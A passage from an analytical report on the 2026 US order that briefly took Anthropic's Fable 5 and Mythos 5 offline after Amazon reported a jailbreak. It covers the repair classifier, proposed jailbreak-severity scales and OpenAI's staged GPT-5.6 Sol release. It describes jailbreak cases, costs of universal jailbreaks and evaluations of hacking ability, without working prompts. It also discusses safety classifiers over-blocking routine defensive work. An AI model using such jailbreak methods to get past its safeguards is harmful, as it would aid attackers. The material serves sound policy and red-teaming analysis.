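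Kessler defended the order on 15 July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's contact with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI.

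Kessler's answer does not make clear whether CAISI examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out, and S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no specific test or result from him. Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so officials already had some results. But Bessent heard about the jailbreak on Thursday and Anthropic received the order on Friday afternoon, which left little more than a day to reproduce the attack and judge how serious it was. A new classifier was tested only after the models were offline.

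Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. It describes the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Sacks described the jailbreak in much more alarming terms, writing that it made a cyber weapon operable. Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of them considered the controls misguided. In its criticism of the order, the R Street Institute, a think tank, quoted a researcher who had read the findings and saw only "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

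Finding a flaw is the first step both in repairing a program and in attacking it, so the same test result can look harmless to a defender and dangerous to an intelligence official. An evaluation could narrow the disagreement by checking whether the jailbreak could produce a working attack or only a list of bugs, whether it worked on other programs, and whether a cheaper model could do the same.

The last question matters only if the purpose of the controls is to stop a model from adding to what an adversary can already do. Hoefer distinguishes this from controlling a model because it has a dangerous capability, even if adversaries could get that capability elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a strong defence under the first theory but almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer takes the second seriously because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so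 waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. The second theory is also easier to apply, since officials can test one model without comparing it with everything else available.

The second theory's weakness is that nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. If the government was applying that theory, it should have been asking the same questions about Anthropic's competitors. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities. This difference in treatment fed suspicions of a grudge, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though Sacks denied any connection.

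Hoefer observed that CAISI could test capabilities, but no published standard linked its findings to particular restrictions. The government may have an internal standard, but without seeing it, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could work out which test result would lead to another shutdown. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that, ten days after choosing a voluntary review framework, the White House used the "least answerable instrument it had".

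### The challenges in Congress and in court

The House letter of 18 June came from Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, a bipartisan group. Besides the legal questions, they asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, which criteria it would use to restore public access, and who in the administration would decide.

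The members requested a reply by 26 June. On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let certain organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the controls ended four days later. The members' main questions remained open. On 3 August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, were still asking for the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions. In their letter (US Senate, 2026), they asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could present technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal.

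On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not have used Fable 5 even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. Legion said it would also ask the court to block the order temporarily while the case went on.

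Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its complaint, Legion also cited the limit on controlling informational materials and said it would permanently lose ground to competitors during the suspension.

Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company said it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter quickly. Anthropic had a reason to negotiate, since a lawsuit could have lasted far longer than the shutdown.

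Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirmed on 31 July that Legion had dropped its suit after access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without settling that question, so Commerce could try the same reading of export law again.

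In July, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary framework in the June executive order. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. That answer gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary tests as compulsory, although the executive order itself creates no licence requirement.

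Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected further rules on frontier releases.

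On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block a model if mandatory testing by qualified third parties found unacceptable risks. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

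In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. That holds if every model has such jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes. But a fair process could still have ended with Fable 5 offline if an independent tester had found Amazon's jailbreak more dangerous than Anthropic did.

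## The tests and the new safeguard that brought Fable 5 back

With both models offline, Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks going through the report and its evidence with Amazon to establish what Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things and trained a new classifier. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

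Anthropic has not given dates for the steps in between, so it is unclear how long CAISI had for its tests. Outsiders learned little during this work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, could only present both sides' accounts. Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak, while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Lutnick's letter of the same day, which partly restored Mythos 5, mentioned "significant progress" in the negotiations.

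### Could weaker models do the same?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

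The exploit demonstration was even less special, since every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Besides those three, these included GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest model line, and version 4.5 was already eight months old.

The order was meant to keep a dangerous capability away from foreigners. If a hostile intelligence service could get the same bug list and exploit code from a Chinese model, keeping Fable 5 offline did not deprive the service of either. The result removes most of the case for the order, unless officials meant to control a dangerous capability wherever they found it.

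However, the comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no hacking ability unique to its Mythos-level models, and that seems right for the flaws Amazon's researchers found. The same technique might have exposed more ability on harder code, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. To rule that out, testers would need to check whether a jailbroken Fable 5 could find flaws that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Anthropic did not mention such a test when it announced the model's return.

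The way Anthropic prompted the weaker models also matters, because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than finding one when told which file to check. Anthropic did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts each model got or how often each succeeded. A model that finds a bug once in 50 tries and a model that finds it every time can both identify it, but the second is far more useful to an attacker. Anthropic had also described the flaws as already known, so some of the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

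CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported so far minor, but it gave comparison results only for Amazon's.

Despite these gaps, the main finding is probably correct. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* said one oddity of the government's decision was that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

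### The new classifier

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to work on its safeguards and doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them. According to SC Media, the safeguards worked in two stages. The first checked the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse, and the second used a classifier. Anthropic had trained its classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated red-teaming systems.

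In early July Anthropic published a detailed list of what these classifiers should stop. The company sorts security requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, self-spreading malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Fable 5 should block all of them.
- High-risk uses are part of a security professional's normal work but could do great harm in the wrong hands, such as writing exploits or breaking into a network to test it. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
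- Low-risk uses mostly help defenders. They include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and fixing known flaws. Any block here is likely to be a false positive.

Under this scheme, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk. Anthropic said the technique had involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Defenders often write short code to prove that a bug is real, which may be why the company did not treat the demonstration as a serious breach. But an official could reasonably conclude from the same list that Fable 5 had done something its safeguards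 were supposed to prevent.

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it worked closely with the government to train a classifier to stop it. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the requests that are blocked. In the comparison test, it found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeats the request from Amazon's report may get much the same answer from it, unless its own safeguards prevent that. The arrangement makes more sense as protection against harder requests, where Fable 5 could do things that Opus 4.8 cannot.

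Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the repair as a single filter tuned to block one technique. Anthropic describes the classifier's target a little more broadly, as the behaviour in Amazon's report, but its figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique. The repair was narrower than the one in 2025, when Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak. That choice is reasonable if the jailbreak was as minor as the company believed, but less so if Amazon's researchers had found one example of a wider weakness.

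### What a 99% block rate means

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with a known technique, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one attempt, 18% for 20, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300.

A patient attacker would therefore probably get through eventually, unless Anthropic closed the account first. If Anthropic banned every account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker with one account would have less than a one-in-five chance of getting through, but the ban would barely hinder someone who could keep opening new accounts.

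Real attempts are not independent. A classifier may block every version of a request for the same reason, so rewording it doesn't help. Or it may miss a particular wording, which then keeps working. The average block rate can be the same in both cases, although the second is much more dangerous.

Small differences near 100% also matter a lot. CyberScoop reported a block rate of 99.9%, while Anthropic announced "over 99%". The chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts falls from 63% at a 99% block rate to about 10% at 99.9%. Telling such rates apart takes many tests. A tester would need about 300 blocks in a row just to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts its figure was based on.

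The rate also doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with the known technique and 10 get through. If they then make 1,000 attempts with a new technique that the classifier blocks only 60% of the time, 400 get through. The company can still truthfully report a 99% block rate for the first technique.

If those 410 answers contain only information anyone could have gotten from Haiku 4.5, they add almost no danger. But a single answer could do serious harm if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that banks rely on.

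Another hypothetical example shows how a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

| Invented figures for one day | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
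|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 16% | 3% |

The wide margin blocks 40 more harmful requests, but it also blocks 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 624 for each additional harmful request. Even a small error rate affects many people because harmless requests are so much more common. Whether the wide margin is worthwhile depends on what the 40 attackers could have done with the answers.

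### What users lost

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. It said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives.

CyberScoop reported that some security professionals had already complained publicly about the original guardrails, which blocked much of their routine defensive work. The outlet expected the new restrictions to make that work even harder. These are the users Anthropic most wants to help, since they find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Many probably have to use a weaker model or a competitor's for these tasks.

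Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, but customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there. Until 7 July, most subscriptions included Fable 5 for up to half of the weekly usage limit. After that, those subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits.

### What outsiders know about CAISI's tests

The public knows CAISI's verdict mainly from one sentence in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested the prior and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The administration had told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its model reviews, so a detailed public report was unlikely.

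Read literally, the sentence applies to both the old and the new safeguards. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, then Fable 5 was already well protected when the government forced it offline, and the new classifier only slightly improved a good system. But Anthropic may have been summarising a more mixed finding, such as that the old safeguards were strong in general but weak against this technique.

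"Extraordinarily strong" is also not a measurement, and readers cannot tell from it how long the testers tried, whether they looked for variations on Amazon's technique or what they would have counted as a failure. Anthropic did not say whether CAISI had the same access to unprotected models and design documents as in 2025.

Lutnick's statement about having worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 confirms that the government was involved. He said the aim was to "ensure alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI, but he gave no technical detail, such as a test result or a standard the model had met. The press nonetheless treated the outcome as a kind of certification. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the safeguards as "US-approved".

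The verdict looks generous given some evidence from before the launch. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that the British institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic has said that no tester found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably unblocked a limited range of behaviour. Still, Anthropic knew before it put the model on sale that a skilled team had got past the safeguards quickly.

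Other models had done worse. CNAS notes that in April 2026 the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

The best public evidence since Fable 5's return comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards. In late July, its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to develop a universal jailbreak for each of four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

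These results support CAISI's verdict, at least in comparison with other companies' models. They are more useful than a phrase like "extraordinarily strong" because a reader can compare the costs. But the export-control order was supposed to protect against foreign military intelligence, and $14,000 is trivial for an intelligence agency. The test looked for universal jailbreaks, so it does not show how cheaply someone could find a narrow one like Amazon's. FAR.AI is also not a complete outsider, since it tests unreleased models for many of the companies it ranks.

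### How to rate a jailbreak

Much of the dispute in June arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it said it was drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that an early version was out.

The draft has four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. Breadth is how many targets or types of attack the same technique works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

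A jailbreak gets a score on each criterion, and the total determines its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but cannot lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

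Under that rule, if weaker models could find all the same flaws and write the same exploit code, the jailbreak in Amazon's report added no capability and belongs at the bottom of the scale.

The jailbreak would have looked more serious on the other criteria. The technique turned up several vulnerabilities, so it would probably score above zero for breadth. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. Its discoverability score could be low or high. A technique that a trusted partner keeps confidential can score zero if it took months of specialist work, but one that is easy to find gets the full score even if nobody has published it.

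The cutoff is sensible, because a technique that yields only harmless information is harmless, however easy or well known it is. But it means the rating of Amazon's report depends entirely on the comparison test, which Anthropic ran on its own product. If that test missed what the technique could do on harder code, the rating is wrong too.

Ratings also change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have given an attacker something extremely valuable. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would provide no capability gain.

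The other tools can include competitors' AI models. If one company sells a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can already get dangerous capabilities from it, so jailbreaks that unlock the same capabilities in better-protected models are rated less serious. Each developer could then point to the least careful one to argue that jailbreaks of its own model add little. The rating would still correctly describe how much a particular jailbreak adds, but a government that relied on it alone could miss the growing danger from all the models together.

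CNAS proposed similar criteria for government use. The criteria cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could reproduce it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agentic tasks. Anthropic has no separate criterion for the last of these, although it matters a lot to an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion.

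The larger difference is that CNAS wants government agencies to do the rating. CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process in which they reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on models from across the industry. The government would then choose a response based on the rating, ranging from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. Under such a system, someone other than Anthropic would have run the comparison test before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

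The case for an outside judge is strong because developers and researchers often disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, draws on its experience of reporting jailbreaks to developers. The companies listen, but they dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has good contacts at many of these companies, so less established researchers probably have a harder time.

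Anthropic opened a new channel on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, and invited outsiders to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers might be using to cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

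The effort to agree on a standard continued into the autumn. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so its proposal probably grew out of the July draft.

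The Forum modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed a common scale, arguing that organisations need one to set priorities when a type of security problem will never be fully solved. The newsletter said the cybersecurity industry took two decades to learn this. A common scale would give companies and officials the same vocabulary, but a government would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model offline.

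### What Anthropic promised the government

When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it also made four commitments to the government, some of which extended work it was already doing.

1. It will give government partners earlier and wider access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators during the tests.
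2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up.
3. It will create teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
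4. It will work with the government and competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

The first two most directly address what went wrong in June. If Anthropic itself had reported Amazon's finding to officials, with a comparison to other models, the government might have had better evidence before it acted.

The second commitment covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not consider the one in Amazon's report significant, so it could have kept the commitment without telling the government about the report. A shared severity scale would help because the company could agree in advance to report every jailbreak above a certain level.

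The third commitment could make government testing much better, because CAISI has a small budget and evaluating frontier models takes a lot of computing power. It also makes the testers more dependent on the company they are testing. That dependence would matter most in a dispute like the one in June, where CAISI might have to tell its own department that Anthropic was wrong.

### A repair process or a bargain?

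The 18 days can reasonably be seen as a repair process that worked, much like the way security teams handle ordinary software flaws. An outside researcher reported a weakness, and the developer and the government examined it together. The developer then built a fix, and government testers tried it before the model returned. FAR.AI's results a month later suggest that the repaired model was among the best protected on the market.

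Others saw a political deal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls on LinkedIn, but he thought the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In his remarks, which CyberScoop reported, he also complained that the same bureau was letting advanced AI chips go to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. He had thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but at least companies could predict what they would require.

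The administration's explanations fit Padilla's reading fairly well. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If the company's conduct was part of the reason for the order, a better classifier could not have been enough to end it. Anthropic also had to show that it would cooperate, which it did through its four commitments. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also cited the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

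Anthropic did repair the safeguard, but the evidence better supports a bargain as the reason the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's comparison test suggested that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new, yet the controls stayed until the company had built a classifier to block it. The government never said what block rate it wanted, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether 95% would have been enough or whether the number mattered. Another developer that followed the same steps still wouldn't know what would satisfy the Commerce Department.

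## Access for approved organisations only: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A government can also reopen a restricted model by choosing who may use it. On 26 June 2026, four days before it cleared Fable 5, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for named organisations. The same day, OpenAI opened its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers after consulting the government about them.

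### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick sent his second letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, two weeks after the order that took both models offline. Under the terms quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

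The letter was formally only an exemption from an export rule. US organisations whose staff were all American had never needed a licence, and had lost Mythos 5 only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. But Anthropic restored access only to the approved organisations, so the annex worked as a list of permitted customers. *Mythos 5 Is Back, But the Government's Approval Model Has Changed* (2026) describes this as a shift from corporate release to government permission.

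Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change, according to The State of AI. A power company that built its security work around Mythos 5 could therefore lose access to it without having done anything wrong. In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reportedly recorded the company's agreement to look for security risks in its models and tell the government about malicious activity, the Center for AI Safety noted.

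The exemption for foreign staff removed one of the June 12 order's worst practical problems. That order had required a licence for each foreign employee who used the model, such as a British or Indian security engineer at an American bank. With the exemption, the bank's place on the list covered all its employees. This is much easier to run, but officials vet the organisation and leave it to vet its own people, so their checks would not stop a spy who works at a listed company.

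Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter made no such exception for Fable 5. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers work with Mythos 5, the less protected version, while they still needed a licence for Fable 5, whose safeguard the company was repairing.

### Why the model with fewer safeguards came back first

This sequence makes sense if the danger depends mainly on the user. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the filters on Fable 5. An approved security team using Mythos 5 has much less need for a jailbreak, because Anthropic gives it access to many of the hacking capabilities that those filters block. Anyone can sign up for Fable 5, so its filters have to stop the criminals among its users, whereas the list of approved organisations is supposed to keep criminals from using Mythos 5.

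Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The model has fewer filters than Fable 5, so he probably meant mainly the selection of users and Anthropic's monitoring of them.

The list also dealt with officials' worry about a South Korean partner's suspected ties to China, since a suspect company can be left off the list. No classifier could have addressed that worry.

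Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, took the continued block on Fable 5 as a sign that the government was still wary of wide access to the underlying technology, even with Anthropic's limits on it. Officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

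The list left out many existing users. In early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only security programme. The new list was roughly half as long. It was about as long as the list the government had approved before the June order, so Commerce may have started from names it already knew.

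A list like this favours organisations that officials already know. Three volunteers who maintain widely used free software may matter more to internet security than a large bank, but they are less likely to have someone in Washington to put their names forward.

Foreign organisations had to wait longer. Semafor reported that governments and companies outside the US did not know when they would get access, and that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on US government decisions. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its remaining partners, so the government apparently kept a say in who could use the model after the legal requirement ended.

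Access therefore returned in the opposite order for foreign customers, who could use Fable 5 again from 1 July while foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: from about 20 customers to everyone

The government stepped in before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, so the company did not have to withdraw anything. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI showed the government the models' capabilities and its release plans in advance. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later the company announced a preview for about 20 unnamed customers.

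Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of organisations. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) repeats that remark and adds that two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, had reportedly asked for access to the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses softer wording, referring to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

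Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week. Feedback differs from approval only if the company can keep a customer that officials object to, and it is not clear that OpenAI ever tried to do so.

OpenAI said publicly that this kind of government access process should not "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to what it called a short-term step because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Meanwhile, it said it would work with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

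OpenAI and several outside groups had tested the models before their release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three "High" for hacking under the company's frontier safety framework, one level below "Critical". A model is Critical if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI ran Sol for days at a time against widely used software, including web browsers. Sol found apparently serious flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete one.

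UK AISI found that Sol was clearly better than GPT-5.5, completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and it already had access to the network. Irregular, a security company, rated Sol's offensive skills as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger, although Sol did find some serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

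OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours (running time on the specialised chips that run AI models) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It said Sol's safeguards against hacking blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, and 20 busy customers could show that quite well. Even if none of them misused the model during the two weeks, that was no reason to expect the same of the public, because OpenAI and the government had chosen them for being trustworthy. Officials therefore had to rely on tests of the safeguards to justify opening the model to everyone.

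*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that CAISI reviewed GPT-5.6 and that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross were also involved. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions and called the process a "collaborative back and forth". Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, which could mean anything from stricter filters to a different release plan.

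*OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) reported on 8 July that the models would be available the next day. They came out on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Stan called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model that a federal review had cleared for release. Later that month, FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, which gives the decision some support.

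### What was the difference between an order and a request worth?

Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed a government order. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without violating any order, and it described its cooperation as voluntary. Yet OpenAI began with about 20 customers, while Anthropic was allowed to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations. The delays were similar, with Mythos 5 offline for 14 days and GPT-5.6 in preview for 13.

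Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were both far above the earlier trend in hacking ability. The models' abilities therefore do not explain why one company got an order and the other a request.

The request probably restricted OpenAI about as effectively as an order would have. The government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival with a few hours' notice, and OpenAI might have received a similar letter if it had refused. Kessler later warned companies that did not follow the voluntary framework, which suggests that refusing was risky. OpenAI was also considering a stock market listing, so a public fight with the administration could have been expensive.

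But avoiding an order let OpenAI announce the restriction on its own terms, propose the first customers and prepare for a staged release. Its customers kept the models they already had, while Anthropic's customers lost a tool that some had built into their products.

For everyone else, the request was harder to challenge than the June 12 order. The order was a legal document, so Legion LegalTech could sue over it and members of Congress could question its statutory basis. A company kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview by an official's feedback would have struggled to identify a decision to appeal, and might not have known that OpenAI had submitted its name.

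Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear officials could favour some companies over others if there are no published criteria or appeals.

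The best argument for the government's approach is that agreeing on a list of approved organisations is much faster than writing a regulation. A list also gives defenders a new hacking tool while keeping it from most attackers. A Commerce spokesman stressed that the department had addressed its concerns about Anthropic "in just two weeks". But officials could have published the criteria for getting onto the list without much delay, even if they kept the names secret.

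Limiting access to approved organisations also leaves much of the work of overseeing users to the company. Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that regulators are turning from the technology itself to who may use it and for what. Developers then have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in when they suspect misuse. They have the technical knowledge to do this, but also a commercial interest in keeping their customers.

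### The attack on Hugging Face

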